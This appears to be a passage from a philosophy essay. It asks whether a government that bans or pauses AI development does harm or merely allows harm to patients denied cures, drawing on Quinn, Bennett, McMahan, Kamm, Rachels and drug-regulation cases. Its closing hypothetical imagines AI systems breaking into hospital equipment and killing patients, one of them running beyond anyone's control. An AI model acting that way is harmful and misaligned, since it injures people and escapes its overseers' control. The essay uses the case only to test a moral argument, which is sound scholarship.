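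A government that enforces a pause takes away protection that somebody else was supplying, as the enemy does, and it acts before the protection has reached anyone, as the woman on the phone does.

A variation on Impoverished Village comes closer to an AI ban than any of the four. Suppose the woman is glad to give the money, but the finance ministry freezes the transfer because it suspects that part of it will be spent on weapons. The villagers die. The ministry acted, the money did not belong to it, and the help had not yet arrived. It sounds wrong to say either that the ministry killed the villagers or that it merely failed to help them.

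### The rival accounts

Quinn and Bennett would say that the ministry did harm, because they treat every removal of a barrier as doing harm rather than allowing it. Quinn does so because the agent's most direct contribution to the death is an action. Bennett holds, roughly, that a person does harm if most of the options open to her would have avoided it. Most of the enemy's other options, such as going home or sitting down, would have left the net where it was. Similarly, most of the things a legislature could do would leave AI developers free to work, so on Bennett's view a legislature that bans AI does harm to those who die for lack of a cure.

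Bennett's test can give conflicting answers when a company halts its own programme. Most of the ways its researchers could spend the year would produce no cure, which suggests that the company merely allows the deaths. But if the programme would have continued unless the directors stopped it, most of what the directors could have done would have left it running, which implies that they do harm. Bennett can accept this because he thinks the distinction has no moral weight. Quinn thinks it has a great deal, so he needs to explain why the woman who phones her accountant has not killed anyone.

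Samuel Rickless goes to the other extreme and follows Foot in treating every removal of a barrier as allowing harm. This commits him to saying that the enemy merely lets the falling man die. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our judgment. If the firefighter himself moves the net to catch five other people, he seems only to let the first man die, and Rickless thinks the same would be true of a passer-by who moved it for that reason. He treats Gallows differently because nothing was threatening the man until the hangman pulled the lever, so the hangman started a harmful sequence instead of clearing the way for an existing one.

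The reply about Gallows is plausible, but the reply about malice is not. Suppose a collector takes the net because it is a rare model, though he bears the falling man no ill will and is sincerely sorry for him. The collector still seems to have killed him. We are probably lenient towards the firefighter more because he saves five people than because he lacks malice. A government therefore cannot show that its ban merely allows deaths by pointing out that it meant no harm.

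Jeff McMahan, who devised Burning Building and Impoverished Village, thinks that some barrier cases involve doing harm and others only allowing it. On his account, someone who withdraws protection merely allows the harm if she provided the protection herself and it either needs more from her or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise she does harm. The doctor therefore allows harm, because the doctor provided the respirator and would have to keep supplying it. The woman also allows harm, because she provided the money and it had not yet reached the village. The enemy does harm, because someone else provided the protection.

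This is the most natural way to sort the four cases, but Gallows is hard to classify if the hangman owns the trap door. The victim would then stay alive only if the hangman's property stayed under his feet, so one could say that the protection requires more from the hangman, and that the hangman merely lets him hang.

McMahan adds that one person can act on behalf of another, or as part of a team, so it does not matter whether the first firefighter or a colleague moves the net to catch the five. This could help justify some AI bans. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the government's help partly because no company wants to slow down alone. If every developer wanted a binding rule, a government that imposed one would be acting on behalf of the people who were going to provide the cures, and its ban would be much like a voluntary pause. But this defence does not cover a ban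 on developers who object.

Other philosophers put barrier cases in a category of their own. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally no worse than allowing harm, other things equal, but worse when the resources the victim needs do not belong to the agent. Timothy Hall calls these cases denials of resources, and holds that their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call them enabling harm, though Foot used "enabling" differently, for a kind of allowing. Someone who enables harm has acted, but no complete causal process runs from the act to the harm. Barry and Øverland think that people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. With Matthew Lindauer, they also ran experiments which they take to show that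 ordinary people treat enabling as a separate category.

The table applies these accounts to three choices. The second and third columns concern people who die of disease because a cure comes late or never. The last column concerns people killed by an AI system after a government let its developers continue.

| Account | A company halts its own programme | A government bans others' programmes | A government permits them |
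|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Allows, if it simply stops work | Does harm | Allows |
| Rickless | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| McMahan | Allows | Does harm, if research towards a cure counts as protection | Allows |
| Hanser | Allows | Prevents people from being saved, with resources that are not its own | Allows |
| Hall | Withholds a resource to which it normally has the right | Denies a resource; how bad this is depends on who has a right to it | Allows |
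| Barry and Øverland | Allows | Enables | Allows |

Accounts that create a third category seem the most accurate about bans, because they do not require us to say that the finance ministry either did harm or merely allowed it. On Hanser's view and on Barry and Øverland's, an enforced pause is harder to justify than a voluntary one but easier to justify than killing the same number of people. Hall's view is harder to apply, because governments make the laws that determine who has a right to what. If a government could ban ownership of advanced AI systems and then defend itself by saying that nobody had a right to the cures, it could never be at fault for denying them. Hall must therefore mean rights that a government can violate by passing a bad law.

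### Governments that permit AI development

All the accounts agree about the last column, but it describes a government that has never intervened. A government that lifts an existing ban removes a barrier between the public and a dangerous technology. Barry and Øverland would say that it enables whatever harm follows, and Quinn would presumably say that it does harm. McMahan would be more lenient, because the government provided the protection itself and would have had to keep enforcing it. The leading proposals would put governments in this position fairly often. Under the Frontier Act, for example, someone would have to decide when a suspended company could resume work.

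Governments also do more than allow harm. A government that pays for a training run, or orders a system for its army, contributes to whatever the system goes on to do. A government that could shut down a dangerous system, but leaves it running because it wants the system's help against a rival state, is more like Quinn's train passenger than a bystander. The passenger lets the train run because it is taking him where he wants to go.

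Bostrom relies on the distinction between doing and allowing when he discusses his essay with readers on the website LessWrong. One reader compares gambling on superintelligence to a scheme that would kill most people now in return for very long lives for the rest. Bostrom replies that even if the two had the same outcomes, there might be reasons to regard killing people by lottery differently from "allowing technological progress to continue". That phrase fairly describes what a permissive government does, but not what a developer does, because a company that launches a superintelligent system is making the progress itself.

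### Cures that nobody has found

On McMahan's account, a person who stops protection before it takes effect can be excused on that ground only if they were the one providing it. The woman may stop her own money on its way to the village, but if her neighbour rang the accountant and impersonated her, he could not defend himself by saying that the money had not arrived. A cure that nobody has found is not yet protecting anyone, so a ban on AI also stops protection before it takes effect. A government could therefore use this excuse for cancelling its own research grants, but not for stopping private research, where it is in the neighbour's position.

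A better defence is that there is no barrier to remove. Suppose the enemy in Burning Building trips the firefighter as he runs up with the net. That seems hardly better than pulling the net away. Suppose instead that ten years earlier the enemy persuaded the town council to close the workshop where someone was going to invent the net. The man would have lived if the workshop had stayed open, but it would be strange to say that the enemy killed him.

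The difference lies in how much other people still had to do, not in the ten years, since a man who plants a bomb with a ten-year fuse is a murderer when it goes off. Someone had to invent the net, a manufacturer had to make it, the fire brigade had to buy it, and a firefighter had to arrive in time. Similarly, someone would have to build the AI system, the system would have to find a treatment, and doctors would have to test it and get it to patients. A ban on developing more capable AI interrupts this process near the beginning, so it is more like closing the workshop than tripping the firefighter. A ban that shut down a system while it was running a successful drug trial would be more like tripping him.

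A critic might say that the same reasoning excuses developers, because many steps also lie between training a system and a catastrophe. But if the catastrophe happens, all of those steps will have taken place, and someone could trace them back to the developer. We can only guess how the steps toward a banned cure would have gone, because they never take place.

The patients' complaint also depends on whether they have any claim to the cure. According to the philosopher Frances Kamm, letting someone die has two essential features that can make it more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only the life he would have had through the agent's help, and saving him would mean imposing on the agent. A company that stops its own work meets both conditions, but a government that bans other people's work meets neither, at least if it was not funding that work. The developers, not the government,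 would have saved the patients, and leaving the developers alone would not have imposed on the government. By Kamm's standard, an enforced pause is not an ordinary case of letting die.

However, Kamm's explanation of why these features matter is less favourable to the patients. She thinks a victim has a stronger claim to what he already has independently of the agent. Someone waiting for an undiscovered cure has only a chance of getting it, perhaps a small one. In a post on the Practical Ethics blog, Kamm writes that a natural disease does not wrong the person it kills, but that other people can wrong him by failing to provide resources he has a right to. Few people think the sick have a right to whatever a private company might invent.

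The sick could have a complaint against a government that bans AI even if they have none against a company that pauses. Suppose a stranger is about to swim through a dangerous current to reach a drowning man. He does not owe the man anything so risky. But if a second stranger holds him back by force, for no good reason, the second stranger wrongs the drowning man as well as the swimmer. A person can have a claim that nobody stop his rescuer even if the rescuer has no duty to save him.

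### The surgeon and the scientist

Two of Bostrom's readers argued about this in the same LessWrong discussion in 2026. Matthew Barnett, who had also opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, wrote that pausing AI development "would likely cause grave harm to billions of currently living people". The other objected that people sue a factory that gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure, or the government agency that refused her a grant.

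Barnett answered by comparing an enforced pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation that would have saved you. The person with the gun harms you, and Barnett thinks a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients in the same way. He contrasts this with someone who simply chooses not to advance medicine. His view is therefore more moderate than Andreessen's, and his example gives him no reason to accuse a company of harming anyone when it pauses voluntarily.

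The other commenter replied that whether someone does harm or allows it doesn't depend on force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient, although nobody forced him to leave. And someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people who might have benefited from her discoveries.

The first of these examples is convincing, but it shows only that there are other ways to harm a patient. A surgeon who has begun an operation has taken responsibility for the patient and has probably kept other surgeons away. The second example depends on how close the scientist was to the cure. If a gunman forces her out a year before she would have found it, her future patients seem to have at most a weak complaint. If he bursts in as she is carrying the only vial to the ward, he seems as bad as the man who threatens the surgeon. The surgeon and the scientist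 differ in how near they are to saving someone. Tripping the firefighter differs from closing the workshop in the same way. In this respect the commenter's analogy fits most AI bans better, because neither the AI systems nor the treatments exist yet.

The commenter offered further evidence that those who slow research do not harm patients. Most people would think it wrong to take revenge on them, would blame the disease for the deaths, and would deny that patients have a right to scientists' work unless the public has already paid for it. The example of the drowning man shows that the last point is not decisive. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to fault. In many places a family cannot sue a bystander who watched a child drown in shallow water, even though he is badly at fault, and the law often protects governments from suits over plainly wrong decisions.

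Barnett eventually said that legal liability did not matter to his argument, which was about whether a death is a harm that we should try to mitigate. The commenter conceded that people who die suffer a harm but said that the disease was responsible for it, which left little to disagree about. In a paper on the nature of harm, Unruh separates what it is to suffer a harm from what it is to harm someone, and allows that people can suffer harm from natural causes. A patient who dies during a pause suffers a grave harm on anyone's view, but it does not follow that the government harmed her.

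The choice of words still matters because, as the commenter pointed out, people expect a stronger justification for a policy that harms people than for one that fails to help them. If Barnett means only that many people who might have lived would die because of a pause, he is counting deaths and must also count those that AI might cause. He acknowledges that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. If he means that the government would be like the gunman, he has left out its reason for acting. The gunman has no reason, whereas a government that bans AI believes, like the finance ministry, that it is protecting other people. Someone who stops a rescue to protect others may be mistaken about the danger, but that calls for a different kind of criticism than stopping it for no reason.

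### Whether governments can merely allow harm

All of these accounts assume that a government can merely allow harm. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule challenged that assumption in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). Some economists had estimated that each execution in the United States prevented several murders, or as many as eighteen in one study. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that if the estimates were right, a state that refused to execute murderers would be responsible for the additional victims, and might be morally obliged to use the death penalty. They said that private people can stay out of a matter, but a government always has to choose a policy for regulating other people, and permitting something is one such policy. They doubted that the distinction between acts and omissions makes sense for governments, and thought it would have no moral importance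 even if it did.

If they are right, the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not favor either a government that bans AI or one that permits it. Neither critics of a ban nor critics of AI could condemn the policy they oppose as killing while treating the alternative as mere inaction.

The fact that governments always choose between policies does not show that they never merely allow harm. A bystander who chooses to watch a child drown in a pond rather than save her has chosen to allow her death. Sunstein and Vermeule have a stronger argument if they mean that governments support what they permit. A state that permits AI development also enforces the developers' contracts and arrests people who break into their data centres. But if a state protects my right to go sailing in bad weather and my boat sinks, the state has not drowned me.

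One of Foot's examples also counts against Sunstein and Vermeule. A judge can prevent a riot that will kill five people, but only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought the judge must not do this, because he would be killing one person to avoid merely allowing five to die. The judge is a state official, so if the distinction did not apply to governments, he would apparently have to frame the man. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that courts should never frame people because the public would stop trusting the courts, but framing the man would still be wrong if nobody found out.

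The law professor Carol Steiker replied to them in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*. She accepts that governments have special moral duties, but denies that these duties make a murder the state failed to deter equivalent to an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing, and an unjustified one is also a distinctive kind of injustice, because it is a punishment that should not have happened.

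Steiker's reply is good on executions, but it does not help either side of the AI debate much. A government does not intend to kill cancer patients by banning AI, or to kill anyone by permitting it, so purpose distinguishes both policies from an execution but not from each other. To show that one policy is harder to justify, a critic has to return to the difference between preventing a rescue and allowing other people to do harm.

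Sunstein and Vermeule are right, at least, that a government has less excuse than a private person for allowing harm, because protecting people is part of its job. Russell's accusation that governments are guilty of a "dereliction of duty" makes sense even if they have only allowed harm. Governments also have a duty to look after public health, as defenders of AI could point out, but a duty to stop one person from recklessly endangering others is usually stricter than a duty to make sure that new treatments arrive as early as possible. Nearly all governments punish reckless endangerment, whereas none promises a cure by a certain date.

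### Regulators who delay a drug

Governments already delay cures deliberately, since most countries bar companies from selling a new medicine until a regulator is satisfied that it is safe and effective. By the time a drug is approved, some patients have died whom it could have saved. People criticise regulators for being slow, sometimes bitterly, but rarely call them murderers. If they are right not to, Andreessen's charge of murder looks exaggerated when applied to an AI pause, because the pause would delay cures that don't exist yet, whereas the drug had already been made.

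Drug regulation also complicates the idea that bans are actions. An official who never acts on an application seems, taken on her own, to allow patients' deaths, because the drug is kept off the market by a law that the legislature passed long ago. But a government should not be able to turn preventing a rescue into merely allowing a death by dividing the work between a legislature and an official. If a man locks a medicine cabinet in January, he cannot say in June that he is only declining to unlock it. We should therefore ask what the state as a whole has done, and the same would apply to a law that made AI developers apply for a licence.

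An American court considered a complaint of this kind in 2007, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. A group representing terminally ill patients wanted access to drugs that had passed only the first phase of testing. It compared the government's refusal to interfering with a rescue, which the common law treats as a wrong. The majority rejected the comparison, partly because nobody had yet shown that the drugs were safe or effective. The judges were deciding only what the US Constitution requires, not whether the policy was right, but their reason has some moral force, because it is hard to say that someone has prevented a rescue if nobody knows whether it would have worked. The point applies even more strongly to a cure that an unbuilt AI system might find.

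The patients in that case nevertheless had one argument that patients cannot use against an AI ban, which is that the danger of the untested drug would have fallen on them and they had agreed to it. A regulator who refuses such a patient protects her from a risk she wants to take when she will soon die anyway, whereas a government that bans dangerous AI protects other people, who have not agreed to the risk. In this respect an AI ban is easier to justify than delaying a drug. It is closer to refusing a patient an experimental virus that might cure her but could also start an epidemic.

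A broad ban on AI is harder to justify than a delay to a drug in another respect, because it could hold up treatments for many diseases at once, while a drug regulator usually holds up one drug at a time. Drug regulators also make exceptions. The US Food and Drug Administration lets some seriously ill patients use unapproved drugs outside clinical trials when they have no good alternative. A government that paused AI could similarly exempt narrow medical systems that pose no serious danger to anyone else. Banning those systems too would prevent people from being saved without protecting anybody.

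## Arguments that doing and allowing harm are morally equivalent

If doing harm is no worse than allowing it, it matters much less whether a ban on AI prevents a rescue or merely fails to provide one. Philosophers have defended the equivalence thesis in two main ways. James Rachels and Michael Tooley describe pairs of people who differ only in that one does a harm and the other allows it, and ask us to agree that neither behaves worse. Jonathan Bennett analyzes the difference between doing and allowing, and argues that such a difference could not matter morally.

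### Smith, Jones and the poisoned whiskey

Rachels wrote *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975) for doctors. The American Medical Association had condemned mercy killing but let doctors stop extraordinary treatment for patients who were about to die. Rachels thought many people accepted this policy because they believed that killing is worse than letting die. To test that belief, he wanted two cases that were exactly alike except that one involved killing and the other letting die, because otherwise nobody could tell what caused a difference in our judgments.

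Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to inherit in the same way and plans to do the same thing, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his help while he watches.

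Rachels's argument has three premises:

1. The two cases are exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Smith would behave worse than Jones.

It follows that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. To support the second premise, Rachels imagines Jones pleading that he only let the boy die, and calls this plea "a grotesque perversion of moral reasoning". He thinks most people disagree with his conclusion because the killings they hear about are mostly murders reported in newspapers, while the cases of letting die mostly involve well-meaning doctors. In his view, people react to the difference in motive and mistake it for a moral difference between killing and letting die.

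Tooley defends a more general claim, the moral symmetry principle. Suppose a process normally leads to some harm, and nothing else about it matters morally. Then starting the process is no worse than intentionally declining to stop it, provided the motives are the same and neither choice has other important effects. *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972) applies the principle only where stopping the process would take minimal effort. *An Irrelevant Consideration* (1980) drops that condition and gives a new example. A man poisons his rich father's whiskey. His brother, who was about to do the same, catches him at it, says nothing, and withholds an antidote he happens to have. Tooley thinks the brothers are equally bad.

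He accepts that killing is usually worse than letting die, and offers three reasons. Killers usually have worse motives. Saving a life may be dangerous or expensive, whereas refraining from killing rarely is. And a person we fail to save may survive some other way, while a killer's intended victim probably won't.

Philip Devine objected to Tooley's principle with the case of a prisoner who refuses to give the enemy information, although the enemy will torture a child until he talks. It seems monstrous to say that the prisoner is as bad as someone who tortures a child to get information. Tooley replied that his principle covers only failing to stop a process, not failing to stop another person from starting one. Our duty to prevent others from doing wrong may be weaker than our duty not to do wrong ourselves.

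Frowe (2007), in *Killing John to Save Mary*, doubts that Tooley can draw this distinction. Suppose Anna pushes a baby's pram so that it rolls down a hill towards a lake, and Betty watches and does nothing. Now suppose the ground is flat, so Anna has to walk the pram into the water, and again Betty only watches. Tooley has to say that Betty is as bad as Anna on the hill but not on the flat. Frowe thinks Betty is equally bad in both places. If she is, the symmetry principle implies that failing to stop a murderer is as bad as murder, and that we have as strict a duty to prevent murders as not to commit them, which Tooley does not believe. He might answer that, to save the baby, Betty would have to interfere with Anna's conduct only on the flat, but catching the pram on the hill would thwart Anna's plan just as thoroughly.

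Tooley's last example has no villains. A machine contains two children, John and Mary. If you press a button, John will die and Mary will be unharmed. If you don't, Mary will die and John will be unharmed. Tooley would toss a coin or, if he had none, be indifferent. This is his fairest test, and it counts against his view. As Frowe says, John's being near Mary is hardly a good enough reason to kill him for her sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Kamm, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander could turn it onto a track where it would kill five others. If Tooley were right, she could toss a coin, but Kamm thinks she clearly must leave the trolley alone.

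### Replies to the matched cases

Scott Hill rejects Rachels's first premise. When Jones reaches the bathroom, he can kill the boy or let him die, but Smith cannot merely let the boy die, because the boy is in no danger until Smith attacks him. Hill therefore adds a case in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

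The third man seems worse, but he also seems to want to do the killing himself, so his motive is different. If he held the boy under only to secure the inheritance, he would look much more like Jones, who was ready to do the same. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, accepts that his cases and Rachels's produce conflicting intuitions, at least one of which must be mistaken. Each side has an explanation of how the other went wrong. Hill has shown that Smith and Jones differ in more than one way, but his example does not establish that killing is worse.

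Kamm questions the second premise. Suppose the boy could be revived, but only if we imposed some loss on the man responsible. Kamm thinks we may kill Smith to revive the boy but may not kill Jones. If she is right, the cases are not morally equivalent, even if we despise both men equally.

Her test is ingenious, though the answer is less obvious when the loss is smaller. If reviving the boy took a pint of blood, we would surely take it from either man. If it took a kidney, most of us would take Smith's without much regret, but opinions about Jones would probably differ. A supporter of Rachels could say that Jones deserves no better, since he went in to commit a murder. Still, the test shows a distinction that Rachels does not consider, between how wicked a person is and how much we may take from him to repair the harm. The difference between killing and letting die might affect only how much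 we may take.

Smith's and Jones's wickedness may also hide a smaller moral difference between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* credits Richard Trammell with the objection that their malice is too overwhelming for us to notice anything else. Bennett shares Rachels's conclusion but agrees with this objection, and in *Morality and Consequences* (1980) he says of Tooley's examples that we cannot trust ourselves to detect "every little drop of moral difference" amid such villainy.

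Kagan objects to the third premise. Rachels assumes that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. Kagan thinks this depends on what he calls the Additive Assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each of its features. He asks why we should add the contributions rather than multiply them, or combine them in some other way.

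Whether Smith's act is worse than Jones's can depend on how the badness of a motive combines with the badness of killing or letting die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious motive scores 10 for badness, a reluctant one 2, killing 6 and letting die 3. If an act is as bad as the sum of its scores, Smith's comes to 16 and Jones's to 13. If an act is only as bad as its worst feature, both come to 10, because malice is the worst feature of each. But if both people were reluctant, the one who killed would score 6 and the one who let someone die would score 3. So under the second rule, Smith and Jones could be equally bad even though killing is often worse than letting die.

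Kagan also points out that one could describe another matched pair in which the killing seems far worse. The same inference from that pair would prove the opposite of Rachels's conclusion, so it cannot be valid for both. Kagan makes this objection even though he criticizes the asymmetry himself. Kamm similarly holds that a property can have different effects in different contexts.

Bennett thinks that a basic reason, one that does not depend on particular circumstances, must count wherever it appears. For example, if a person's loneliness is ever in itself a reason to think a situation bad, it always is. The opposing idea is that a basic reason can count in some cases and not in others. Bennett says he has never seen a version of this idea clear enough to discuss. But the rule that an act is as bad as its worst feature is a clear version, even if nobody should believe it.

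Kagan's objection also raises a problem for defenders of the asymmetry. If the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in some contexts but not others, a person who uses it to condemn building AI has to show that it matters in AI development, and an example about a bathtub or a pond will not be enough to show that.

Quinn has the best reply. The asymmetry is a claim about what it takes to justify an act, and Smith and Jones have no justification at all. In Quinn's example, your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep ordinary citizens out, because the police sometimes have good reason to enter. Yet police who break in without justification behave at least as badly as a burglar. Quinn thinks that blame for violating a right depends far more on the motive and the expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden. In the same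 way, killing could need a much stronger justification than letting die even though an unjustified killing is no worse than an unjustified letting die.

If Quinn is right, the bathtub cases do not undermine the moral asymmetry between doing and allowing harm. Rachels could still be right about euthanasia, since Quinn's argument does not forbid harming people who agree to it, and many of the patients Rachels discusses want to die.

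### The village and the well

To answer Quinn, a critic needs a matched pair of cases in which the agents have some justification. Bennett designed such a pair and deliberately left out malice. In both cases, a village in southern Africa that Bennett knows from fieldwork is about to lose its water because of a dam upstream. In the first, he could provide a well by giving 10% of his income until he retires, but he keeps his money and the village declines. In the second, he has lost 10% of his income and can make up the loss by claiming a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. He sues and wins the money, and the village declines.

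Bennett asks readers to vary how much he would lose and how much the villagers would gain. He expects that keeping the money would be disgraceful whenever the lawsuit would be, and that the lawsuit would be permissible whenever keeping the money would be. Because this tests whether each choice is justified, it avoids Quinn's objection to Rachels.

But Bennett may not have found a case of doing harm. If he has a good claim to the trust fund, then by suing he only keeps something the village needs, as he does when he declines to give. McMahan or Woollard could say that he allows harm in both versions. The case would be clearer if Bennett could recover his income only by poisoning the village's old well. Most people think he may refuse to give if giving would ruin his career, but not that he may poison the well for the same reason.

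Bennett partly recognizes this problem. He adds a third version of the case, in which he phones his accountant to stop the gift. McMahan later based his Impoverished Village case on this version. Nobody thinks the phone call is worse than simply not giving, and Bennett says that winning so easily suggests he has missed the point. He says his critics may have a different distinction in mind, one that treats phoning the accountant as just a way of not giving. He asks them to define that distinction without relying on moral judgments they have already made.

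### Bennett's count of alternatives

Bennett accepts the equivalence thesis mainly because of his analysis of the distinction. He avoids the ordinary words for it because he thinks they contain hidden moral judgments. For example, whether we say that you killed a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was your job. He instead separates what happens because a person did something from what happens because she didn't.

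Suppose a vehicle is on a slope above a cliff. In one story, John pushes it over the edge. In another, it is already rolling, and John does not put a nearby rock in its way. Bennett points out that only a tiny proportion of the ways John could have moved his body would have destroyed the vehicle in the first story, while almost all of them would have in the second.

Bennett compares movements that are equally specific, since there are infinitely many ways of moving and counting them all seems impossible. For each way John could push the vehicle, there is an equally specific movement that is nearly the same but misses, as if he had lost his sense of direction. So there are at least as many harmless movements as harmful ones. John could also make many movements that are nothing like a push, such as scratching his ear or walking home, so the harmless movements far outnumber the harmful ones.

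His argument runs as follows:

1. When a person does harm, most of the ways she could have moved would have avoided it, and when she allows harm, most of them would not. No other clear line lies close to the ordinary distinction.
2. The number of alternatives that would have led to the same harm has no bearing on how bad her conduct is.
3. Nothing else that separates killing from letting die makes killing worse.

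So killing is no worse than letting die, other things equal. The second premise is very plausible, because a man who is to blame for a disaster can hardly be less to blame because most of the other things he might have done would also have led to it.

Bennett supports the third premise by examining what else "letting die" and "killing" require in ordinary usage. To let someone die, a person must know about the danger and have some responsibility for dealing with it, which makes her conduct worse, if anything. To kill someone, a person must bring about the death without another agent stepping in between, but nobody would excuse a woman because she hired an assassin instead of shooting her husband herself. The death must also not depend on a string of coincidences. Suppose I kick a rock that starts a landslide only because thunder happens to strike at the same moment, and the landslide sends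 a wave down a river just as you are wading across. I may not have killed you, but Bennett thinks the coincidences excuse me only because I could not have foreseen them.

Bennett also explains why killing seems worse than letting die. A rule that requires you to do something limits you to a small part of the range of things you could do, and everything in that part may be unpleasant or expensive. A rule that forbids something leaves you the rest of the range. Similarly, being confined to Liechtenstein is harder to bear than being banned from it. So it is usually easier to avoid killing people than to save them, and we rightly blame people more for harms they could easily have avoided. Bennett thinks that when avoiding either harm would be equally hard, there is no moral difference between them.

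### Henry and the assassin

Quinn argues against the first premise with two cases about a man called Henry. In the first, adapted from Bennett, fine dust is floating above an electric circuit. If Henry stays completely still, the dust will settle and set off an explosion that kills Bill, but any movement will keep the dust in the air. In the second, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all.

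Bennett's count gives the wrong answer in both cases. If Henry sits still while the dust settles, almost anything else he could have done would have saved Bill, so Bennett has to class sitting still with pushing the vehicle. If Henry waves an arm in front of the motion detector, almost any other movement would also have killed Bill, so Bennett has to class the wave with not moving the rock. Yet Henry seems to let Bill die by sitting still and to kill him by waving. Quinn adds that Henry may stay still under the dust if he has to do so to save five other people, but may not set off the motion detector to save five.

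Bennett answers that we are relying on a rule of thumb. In real life, staying still is nearly always just one of many ways to fail to prevent something, and only in contrived cases is it almost the only way to bring something about. People therefore assume that anyone who stays still is allowing harm rather than doing it. In Bennett's counterexample, Agent finds himself sitting on Patient's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, so if he stays still and she suffocates, he surely kills her.

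Bennett is right about that case, but his count of alternatives does not explain it well. Agent's weight is crushing Patient, whereas Henry's body does nothing to Bill. If Agent were sitting on the floor beside her and could save her by making any movement, he would seem to let her die, although the count would be the same. Bennett suggests that we also care whether the harm would have happened if the agent had been asleep. On that view, Henry would seem to do something if he had to strain to keep still. Perhaps he would, but then the count is only part of the ordinary distinction.

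Howard-Snyder objects with the case of Sassan, an assassin who is aiming at Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching from across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor by shooting Baxter, but he shoots Victor instead. Nearly everything else Sassan could have done would also have left Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that he merely allowed the death. His position is much like that of Franz, whose colleague Hans was ready to take his place.

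Bennett replied that the harm was Victor's dying at that moment, since he would have died slightly later if Baxter had fired instead. Howard-Snyder changes the story so that Baxter's shot would have killed him at exactly the same time. One might then say that Sassan is responsible for Victor's dying from this particular bullet, but Howard-Snyder can give Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's gun, so that the same bullet would kill Victor either way. Bennett can also say, as he does of his account in general, that he is not trying to match the word "killing" exactly.

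This last answer is not enough, because Bennett wants to draw a conclusion about killing and letting die, not just make a clear distinction of his own. He sets aside killings that fall on the "didn't" side of his line, such as starving a baby, on the ground that they are also cases of letting die. But Sassan's shot falls on the "didn't" side too, and nobody would call it letting die. Bennett's argument therefore fails to cover an ordinary shooting when a backup assassin is nearby.

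Woollard has suggested applying the test to the conduct instead of the harm, a repair like the one she offers Quinn. Most of Sassan's alternatives would have made it false that he pulled the trigger, so he counts as doing harm. However, this weakens the second premise, because whether Sassan pulled the trigger is less obviously irrelevant than the number of ways in which Victor might have died.

### Whether any account could do better

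More generally, Bennett and Kagan doubt that any account of the distinction can both sort cases as we ordinarily do and identify something that matters morally. Bennett's count is precise but morally trivial. Drawing the line by who owns the money or the safety net matters more and fits our judgments better, but Bennett would object that ownership is already a moral idea.

This complaint proves less than he needs. It would be circular to define killing as wrongly causing a death, because killing would then be worse by definition. But saying that a car is mine does not settle whether damaging it is worse than failing to repair it. Quinn and Woollard argue separately that doing harm is worse than allowing it, starting from the idea that people's bodies belong to them, and a critic has to answer that argument. Still, Kagan and Bennett are right that defenders of the distinction need some explanation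 for it. If every account fails, the asymmetry will rest only on intuitions about cases.

Samuel Scheffler tries to defend the distinction without choosing an account of it. A person who holds herself to a moral requirement believes she has reasons to act one way rather than another, and takes responsibility for controlling her conduct accordingly. Controlling her conduct is something she does, rather than merely allows. So, Scheffler argues, she already attaches special importance to what she does.

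Scheffler then argues that the requirements themselves must reflect this importance. If morality required only that we bring about the best available results, we would have to see ourselves and others as mere instruments for producing them. But when we think someone deserves blame, we do not first ask whether blaming her would do any good. He concludes that our practice of treating one another as responsible agents requires "some distinction of this kind".

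But Jones also controls his conduct. He decides to stand still and watch, and we blame him for it. Holding people responsible seems to require distinguishing what is up to a person from what isn't, and that distinction would not separate Smith from Jones. Scheffler may have shown that a morality concerned only with results leaves something out, but that does not show that killing is harder to justify than letting die.

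### A matched pair about AI

In a hypothetical example, Reed and Shaw run separate AI companies, and each has bet a fortune that shares in a chain of hospitals will collapse. Reed releases a system that she knows will break into the hospitals' equipment and kill a thousand patients. Shaw has the same plan, but before he can act, he learns that a rival's identical system is already running in the hospitals and that nobody at the rival can control it. Shaw has a code that would shut it down at once, but he keeps it to himself, and a thousand patients die.

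The rival's system has to be running on its own, because Tooley's principle does not cover failing to stop other people from starting something. If it is, Shaw seems about as wicked as Reed, just as Jones seems about as wicked as Smith.

Quinn's reply applies here too, as we can see by giving Reed and Shaw a better reason. Suppose that a different failure is about to kill five thousand people elsewhere. Reed can prevent it only by releasing her lethal system. Shaw can prevent it only by assigning his one available engineer to it, which means leaving the rival's system running. Both now want to save the five thousand, and in each case a thousand other people will die if they do. It seems clear that Shaw may leave the rival's system running, but much less clear that Reed may release hers.

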